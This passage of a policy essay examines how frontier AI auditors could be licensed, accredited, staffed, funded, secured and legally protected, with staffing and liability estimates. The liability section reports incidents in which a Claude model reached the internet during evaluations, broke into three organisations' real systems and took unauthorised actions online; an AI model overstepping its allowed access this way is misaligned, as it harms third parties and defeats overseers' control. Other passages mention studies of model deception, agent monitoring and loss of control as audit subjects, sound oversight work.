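Staffing the regulator is the harder problem, because an inspector who reviews a study of deception in models must understand the subject about as well as the people who did the study, and those people are scarce. The regulator would also be exposed to politics, as the PCAOB has been. These are reasons to protect its budget and appointments by law, but they don't justify letting frontier developers continue to choose auditors whom nobody inspects.

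### Licensed verification organisations

Fathom's main proposal, set out in *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, is a market of private "independent verification organisations". A government would set safety goals and authorise expert bodies independent of both industry and the state. These bodies would write the technical criteria for meeting the goals, and AI companies could volunteer for certification.

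Companies need a reason to volunteer for certification. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described an arrangement in which companies certified to a higher standard of care, in an area such as children's safety, would get some protection from liability. Fathom's co-founder was then revising SB 813, a failed California bill, including the kind of legal protection it offered.

California's SB 813, which became law in September 2026, creates a framework for verification organisations (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The scheme is still new, and the governor released a roadmap for implementing the state's AI laws only on 18 November (Fathom, 2026).

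Other states have been more cautious. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom. An earlier version of Virginia's law would have required the state's IT agency to license verification organisations. The version that passed, the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, ordered a study instead, with a report due by 1 November 2026.

The design has an advantage over ordinary accreditation because it doesn't need a finished international standard. An organisation that finds a better way to test a companion chatbot for children can use it at once. But companies may choose whichever organisation has the easiest criteria, which is also a risk with the federal draft.

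Fathom answers that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field". This should work for common harms. If parents keep reporting that a certified chatbot sends sexual messages to children, the licensing agency will soon know that something is wrong.

Judging verifiers by their track records would work badly for rare disasters. Suppose a careful verifier certifies products that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, while a lax one certifies products with a 1 in 200 chance. If each certifies 20 products, the careful verifier has a 90% chance of going five years without a disaster, and the lax one has a 61% chance. The agency could therefore learn very little from a clean record about whether a verifier was careful. For catastrophic risks, it would have to examine how verifiers work, as an accreditation body or the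 PCAOB does.

### Why the UK is starting with people

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance: supporting credentials for individuals, certification of particular processes such as a bias audit, or accreditation of whole firms. It decided to begin with credentials for individuals.

The roadmap gives several reasons for delaying process certification. Assurance firms often design a new combination of tests for each client, so there may be no standard process to certify. Certification can also be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an established scheme for certifying the security of IT products, approval took six months to a year on average. Most importantly, experts don't yet agree on the best methods, so a certificate might suggest agreement "where it does not exist". The roadmap also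 cites a World Privacy Forum report that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm, and certifying those tools would make the harm worse.

Firms are hard to accredit because there are few standards to accredit them against. One is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers AI management systems, so accreditation is much further along for firms that certify those systems than for organisations that test models.

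Individual credentials can develop in stages. Under DSIT's AI assurance roadmap, a consortium was to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the necessary skills and list the information that assurance firms need from clients. Formal certification or registration would come later, perhaps starting with auditors, because auditing is relatively mature. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the work is now under way, and BCS, the professional body for IT, is leading on professional credentials.

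Brown would start with accreditation instead. He argues that outsiders can't tell whether a company is equipped for the work, and that people whose LinkedIn profiles "sound amazing" may never have done any of it. The disagreement is partly about what each scheme can fix. One reason to start with people is that statistical skill stays useful when testing methods change. But a skilled auditor can still work for a firm with a conflict of interest, as Gujarat's recertified audit teams did.

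### Credentials for individuals

Auditors can already choose from a confusing number of credentials. ForHumanity, a non-profit, writes audit criteria for laws that affect AI and trains people to apply them. Brown says the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors is developing a code of conduct and a way to recognise training courses. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, has a credential for auditing AI, and the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has one for AI governance. Brown's company, BABL AI, sells its own credential, so Brown has a commercial interest in the subject.

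When the UK published its roadmap, no organisation with UKAS accreditation issued any of the existing credentials. That changed on 18 August 2026, when, according to PECB (2026), UKAS accredited PECB to certify people who implement or audit AI management systems. TRECCERT has a similar accreditation from the American body ANAB. PECB and TRECCERT both work under ISO/IEC 17024, the standard for organisations that certify people.

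These two schemes give employers better evidence that a credential reflects competence. But they cover management systems, so a PECB-certified auditor would be the wrong expert to look for deception in a model. The roadmap's research found that governance auditors need skills such as leadership and strategy, while technical assessors need deep knowledge of complex AI systems, so a single title for both would mislead clients. Patrick Sullivan, of the compliance firm A-LIGN, similarly complains in Fathom's article that the term "AI audit" covers activities as different as a governance review and a test for bias.

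### Whether accreditation keeps out good evaluators

The experts who know most about dangerous models often work for small organisations that have never done a conventional audit. A law requiring something like ISO/IEC 42006 might exclude a researcher who had spent five years finding ways around models' safeguards but accept an IT manager with a year of AI experience and ten days of auditing. The standard also requires certifiers to carry insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. A small non-profit would struggle to find enough cover to certify one of the largest AI companies.

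Certifiers can partly solve the first problem by hiring outside specialists. A technical expert can advise an audit team without being a qualified auditor, as long as an auditor accompanies them. But ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers from outsourcing the audit to another organisation. BSI could hire one of METR's researchers as an adviser, for example, but it couldn't ask METR to carry out part of the audit and reach its own conclusion.

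It would be better to accredit auditors for specific kinds of audit. A group of six people could qualify to test whether models can help people make biological weapons without showing that it can also audit a company's hiring policies. Governments could pay the fees of small applicants. A few good evaluators would probably still decide that the paperwork wasn't worth it, so regulators should let anyone publish an evaluation and require accreditation only for audits that carry legal weight.

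### Whether it rewards paperwork and freezes methods

An applicant can look competent on paper without being competent. In NABCB's checklist, the certifier lists the document that deals with each requirement, and an assessor marks "yes" or "no". The checklist is only one part of the process, and watching auditors at work is a stronger test. However, an observer may not notice what an auditor misses, because the observer doesn't know what there was to find.

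An accreditor could test technical evaluators by planting flaws in models. It might give each applicant models with ten hidden flaws and require them to find at least six. A good evaluator with an 80% chance of finding each flaw would pass 97% of the time, while a poor one with a 30% chance would pass only 5% of the time. The accreditor would need new flaws regularly, because applicants would learn the old ones, and success with planted flaws may not carry over to natural ones. Passing such a test would still be much better evidence of skill than a list of qualifications.

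Accreditation could also preserve bad methods, because an evaluator approved for one test has a reason to keep using it after a better one appears. The roadmap makes this objection to certifying processes. Fathom replies that the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would license competing organisations and let them improve their methods instead of writing one method into law. In its article on evaluators, Fathom also says standards should be "floors, not ceilings".

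That reply is only partly convincing because, as Brown points out in the same article, results are hard to compare when everyone uses a different method. ISO/IEC 17025 offers a reasonable compromise by letting laboratories develop their own methods if they can show that the methods work. An AI evaluator could then adopt a new test at any time if it also retested earlier models for comparison, as METR did when it changed its tasks.

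## What independent auditing bodies need in order to work

Accreditation can show that an organisation knows how to audit an AI developer, but the organisation may still lack available staff and the right to require the developer to answer its questions.

### Specialist staff

An auditor without the right specialists can't investigate all of a developer's claims in depth, as METR found with Anthropic's February report.

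Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that few people have both the technical and governance knowledge that AI auditing requires, and that the companies they would audit often lure them away. METR offers salaries of up to $503,000 and still can't find enough people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money it needed but was limited by a shortage of talent. METR hired researchers and experienced managers in the spring (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026), but Barnes wanted a team many times larger.

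Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggests building "dream teams", which might combine people from an audit firm, a cybersecurity testing company, an AI safety non-profit and a university. No member would need to know everything, but each team would still need at least one of the scarce specialists.

### How many auditors a regular system would need

METR's study of research speed at Anthropic gives a rough measure of the staff time a third-party evaluation can take. According to Bot Mutiny, the study took about 2.5 full-time staff 11 weeks, or about 27.5 person-weeks.

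Suppose auditors assess the six companies in the White House accord. They examine each company twice a year in four risk areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research. The calculation is:

- 6 companies × 4 areas × 2 rounds = 48 assessments a year;
- 48 × 27.5 = 1,320 person-weeks;
- 1,320 ÷ 46 working weeks = 28.7, or about 29 full-time assessors.

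These numbers multiply together, so doubling any of the first three doubles the answer. The size of each assessment matters most because it is the least certain. METR's *Updates* lists two much smaller jobs, in which outsiders tested companies' systems for monitoring AI agents. The job at Anthropic took one person three weeks, and the one at OpenAI took two people three weeks. Apollo Research's four-month project at OpenAI is much larger and will take about 102 person-weeks if all six team members work full-time.

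| Change to the assumptions | Person-weeks a year | Full-time assessors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,320 | 29 |
| One round a year | 660 | 14 |
| Four rounds a year | 2,640 | 57 |
| A full assessment in one area, and two people for three weeks in each of the others | 546 | 12 |
| Every assessment as large as Apollo's project | 4,896 | 106 |

METR had 35 staff in August, including people who do no assessments. Supplying 29 assessors would take most of those staff away from building benchmarks, testing models before release and investigating incidents. If each assessment also needed two person-weeks of peer review, and every four assessors and reviewers needed one manager or security specialist, the work would require about 39 people, more than METR's entire staff.

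A shared deadline could make the shortage worse. The estimate assumes that auditors move from one assessment to the next all year. If a law required all 24 assessments in a round to finish on the same date, and each took 11 weeks, 60 people would have to work at once. Staggered deadlines would avoid this at no extra cost.

The estimate may be too high for some companies, such as Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. Auditors should also work faster once they know a company. The estimate may be too low for biology, where a thorough assessment could require laboratory work. A virologist can't take over from someone who studies deception in models, so assessors are not interchangeable.

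Still, 29 assessors would be affordable. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that studies frontier AI auditing, has budgeted $13 million for 14 staff over two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, 29 people would cost about $13.5 million a year, less than a fifth of the $71 million in commitments that METR raised in six months. This supports Barnes's view that people are scarcer than money.

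Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes someone at METR who wrote that independent evaluators feel "woefully under-resourced" and were struggling to keep up with new models, check developers' safety claims and carry out all the assessments companies and governments requested. METR has an interest in attracting recruits and donors, but the complaint is consistent with the estimate.

### Computing resources

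An evaluator who can't afford enough computing power will underestimate what a model can do, as in the hacking test that stopped at 10 million tokens.

Most evaluators accept help with the cost of testing from the companies they study. METR uses free tokens from these companies, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered credits to AVERI. According to Kahn, the EU's code of practice asks developers of models with systemic risk to give external evaluators free access for testing.

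Free tokens are less worrying than a fee because nobody can spend them on salaries, but a company could still weaken an inconvenient evaluation by supplying too few. The amounts are substantial. Thieves who stole access to METR's account, as described below, used about $600,000 of credits in three weeks. If each of the 48 assessments needed that much, the credits would cost $28.8 million a year, about twice the cost of the assessors. A law or contract could therefore set a minimum allowance before the evaluation starts and let the evaluator decide how to use it.

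Evaluators also need software that can run thousands of tests reliably. METR has released its platform, Hawk, for anyone to use, and at least one government unit has adopted it. Shared software saves small evaluators a lot of work, though a fault in it could affect many organisations' results.

### Security fit to hold a developer's secrets

A careless evaluator could leak a developer's training methods or give criminals access to a model without safeguards. Developers would then have good reason to refuse access to every other evaluator.

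In a February post on confidentiality, METR (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its answers. METR checks new employees' backgrounds, practises responding to awkward questions with them, and has its security tested at least once a year. It also warns staff that denying access to a model can reveal information, because people may draw conclusions if someone later declines to deny it.

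These precautions did not prevent two security incidents, which METR (2026) disclosed in August. In March, a researcher ran AI agents through a web application on a personal cloud server. A flaw in the application, which AI had largely written, silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the site, asked one of the agents for its API key (the password that lets software use a company's models), and used the key for three weeks.

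METR didn't notice sooner because its own evaluations use huge numbers of tokens and often produce strange errors. The credits were free, so there was no spending limit and no bill that could have alerted METR. The key gave access only to public models, and METR found no sign that the attacker had reached anything else.

In May, METR learned from a tip-off that hackers were targeting it, possibly to gain access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing passwords. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database was supposed to contain only results from non-sensitive models but also held some sensitive material. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR paid a reward. The hackers had probed that part of the site, but METR found no evidence that they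 had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public website from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual spending. It deserves credit for publishing the details, although it first showed the post to several AI companies and made minor wording changes at their request. The incidents also show the limits of certification. METR already had a SOC 2 Type I report, which covers the design of an organisation's controls on a given date, but that design may not cover a researcher's personal server or a misplaced file.

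Stricter secrecy lowers the quality of audits. If only three people at an evaluator are allowed to see a model's answers, none of their colleagues can check their grading. An evaluator could reduce this problem by clearing one extra person for each project solely to look for mistakes.

### Legal protection for good-faith testing

Many useful tests begin without the developer's permission. Suppose a university researcher sets out to ask the health assistant 3,000 dosage questions. After 500, the company's software wrongly flags the questions as abuse and closes the account. Even if every answer was safe, 500 are far too few to show that the assistant meets the dosage criterion. The company might also threaten to sue the researcher for breaching its terms of use.

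A safe harbour is a promise, made by a company or written into law, to protect testers who follow certain rules. The legal part protects them from lawsuits, and the technical part stops the company from closing their accounts. The rules might require testers to avoid other people's private data and to warn the company before publishing a dangerous flaw.

Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop called for both kinds of protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Harley Geiger, of the Hacking Policy Council, said that existing law provides for software security testing but needs to explicitly cover other AI risks, such as discrimination. A researcher who makes a chatbot reveal a password might therefore be better protected than one who shows that it gives worse advice to women. Deb Raji, who has audited algorithms,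 said that auditors also lack protection against retaliation.

Testers also need somewhere to report what they find. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that software security has established rules for reporting flaws, but that he had to improvise for AI. A flaw in one model can affect every company that has built a product on that model, and it isn't clear which of them a tester should tell. Avijit Ghosh, of Hugging Face, presented a scheme for coordinated disclosure that includes a way to settle disputes over whether something is a flaw.

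So far, developers have given the clearest protection to evaluators they invite. OpenAI told the workshop about its network of outside red-teamers and its work with government institutes. Ilona Cohen, of the security company HackerOne, said its programmes had reduced the legal risk for participants. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with evaluators in 2026 likewise cover named organisations. They don't help a student who finds a problem on her own, and a company that chooses its testers can exclude its harshest critics.

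Companies fairly object that criminals could pose as researchers. A safe harbour can address this by protecting testers based on their conduct rather than their stated motives. For example, it could cover a person who obtains instructions for a nerve agent and reports them privately, but not one who posts them online. Even invited auditors may need protection, and Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, proposes legal safe harbours for those whose findings are unwelcome to companies.

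### Liability and insurance

A developer's safe harbour can't waive the rights of anyone else harmed by a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a third-party evaluation environment and broke into three organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions that a Claude model also took unauthorised actions online during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

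If a test of an AI system shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital might sue the developer, the evaluator or both. The contract between the developer and the evaluator should settle beforehand who pays. Otherwise, a small evaluator might avoid the most realistic tests, or run them and go bankrupt after one accident.

An auditor may also face claims from people who relied on a mistaken report, as TÜV Rheinland did from women with PIP implants. The more an auditor could owe in damages, the more it is worth spending to avoid mistakes. Suppose an extra month of testing costs $200,000 and reduces the chance of missing a dangerous fault by one percentage point. If missing the fault would cost the auditor $50 million in damages, the extra month saves an expected $500,000, which is more than it costs. If the law caps damages at $10 million, the expected saving is only $100,000, and an auditor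 who cared only about money would skip the extra testing.

The federal discussion draft would give careless auditors immunity, so auditors would usually save nothing by being careful. Unlimited liability would be no better if it drove careful auditors out of the market. A reasonable compromise would make auditors liable for carelessness up to a cap and require them to carry insurance for that amount. Insurers could charge careless auditors more, though they would have little data for setting prices.

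Developers' insurance could also encourage audits. Kahn reports that insurers might require an audit before covering an AI company or a business that depends on its models. Because an insurer would have to pay for accidents, it has more reason than the developer to want a strict audit. But its losses are capped at the policy limit. With a $100 million limit, it would lose as much in a $100 million accident as in a $100 billion one, so it would have little reason to pay for research into the worst disasters.

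### Authority to obtain answers

An auditor who depends on a company's goodwill can't insist on an answer. During METR's study at Anthropic, the company stopped METR's check on how Anthropic divided computing power between capabilities and safety, and METR could only report this. METR's earlier study of rogue AI agents also required the consent of all four companies involved. METR thanked them for giving it more access and editorial independence than previous outside evaluations had, and said such assessments should happen periodically across the industry.

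A public body can have stronger powers, as the European Commission does under the AI Act. A law could go further by letting an auditor demand specific documents by a set deadline and interview staff without managers present.

However, people can become less forthcoming when the law compels them to answer. A company that feared a fine might have its lawyers rewrite every reply to an auditor's questions. Auditors could keep relying on informal conversations and use their legal powers only when a company refuses an important request.

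### Public, private and mixed bodies

A government body can use such powers without worrying about repeat business. The main risk is political control. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the White House recently asked officials at the US government's AI testing centre to report informally to one of its offices. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. A company with friends in the White House could now hope for help if it disliked a test result, though the article doesn't prove that anyone has changed one.

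Private firms can grow faster and raise salaries without asking a legislature, but they also face pressure to cut corners. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by a working auditor, warns that careless firms can undercut those that do the job properly. An audit that took six person-weeks would use less than a quarter of the labour of METR's, which took 27.5, and many clients couldn't tell the difference. The auditor would benefit from rules that exclude cheaper rivals, but the warning may still be right.

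Non-profits avoid some of this pressure but depend on donors. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Such ties could influence which dangers an evaluator studies, but they don't show that its results are wrong.

METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. AVERI accepts them from current and former employees who are not executives. Brundage, who co-founded AVERI after leaving OpenAI, says these donors "know where the bodies are buried". AVERI's other funders include Fathom, which campaigns for licensed verifiers, and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells certification linked to insurance. Both would benefit from wider demand for audits, although no single donor provides most of AVERI's money.

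AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target by its launch in January 2026. It wants frontier AI audits to become effective and universal, but it does not intend to conduct audits itself beyond some pilot projects. This is sensible because an organisation that helps write audit standards would have a conflict of interest if it also sold audits. AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, the standard for evaluators' working conditions, which Brundage regards as an early "bronze standard". He wants a more detailed "gold standard" that would specify, for example, when auditors should see information about training.

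Brundage favours a mixed public-private body, modelled on the PCAOB, to oversee auditors. It would pay more than the government does but remain democratically accountable, and it could impose fines or withdraw accreditation. A simpler arrangement already exists in Europe, where METR has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss of control. This gives the office, which has legal powers, access to expertise that would be hard to recruit on a public salary.

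A mixed system seems best for frontier AI, provided that several outside organisations do the technical work and the public body can compel answers. It would still lose staff to developers. If a fifth of 29 assessors left each year and each replacement took six months to find and train, about three posts would be empty at any time. The system would therefore need about 32 posts to keep 29 assessors at work.
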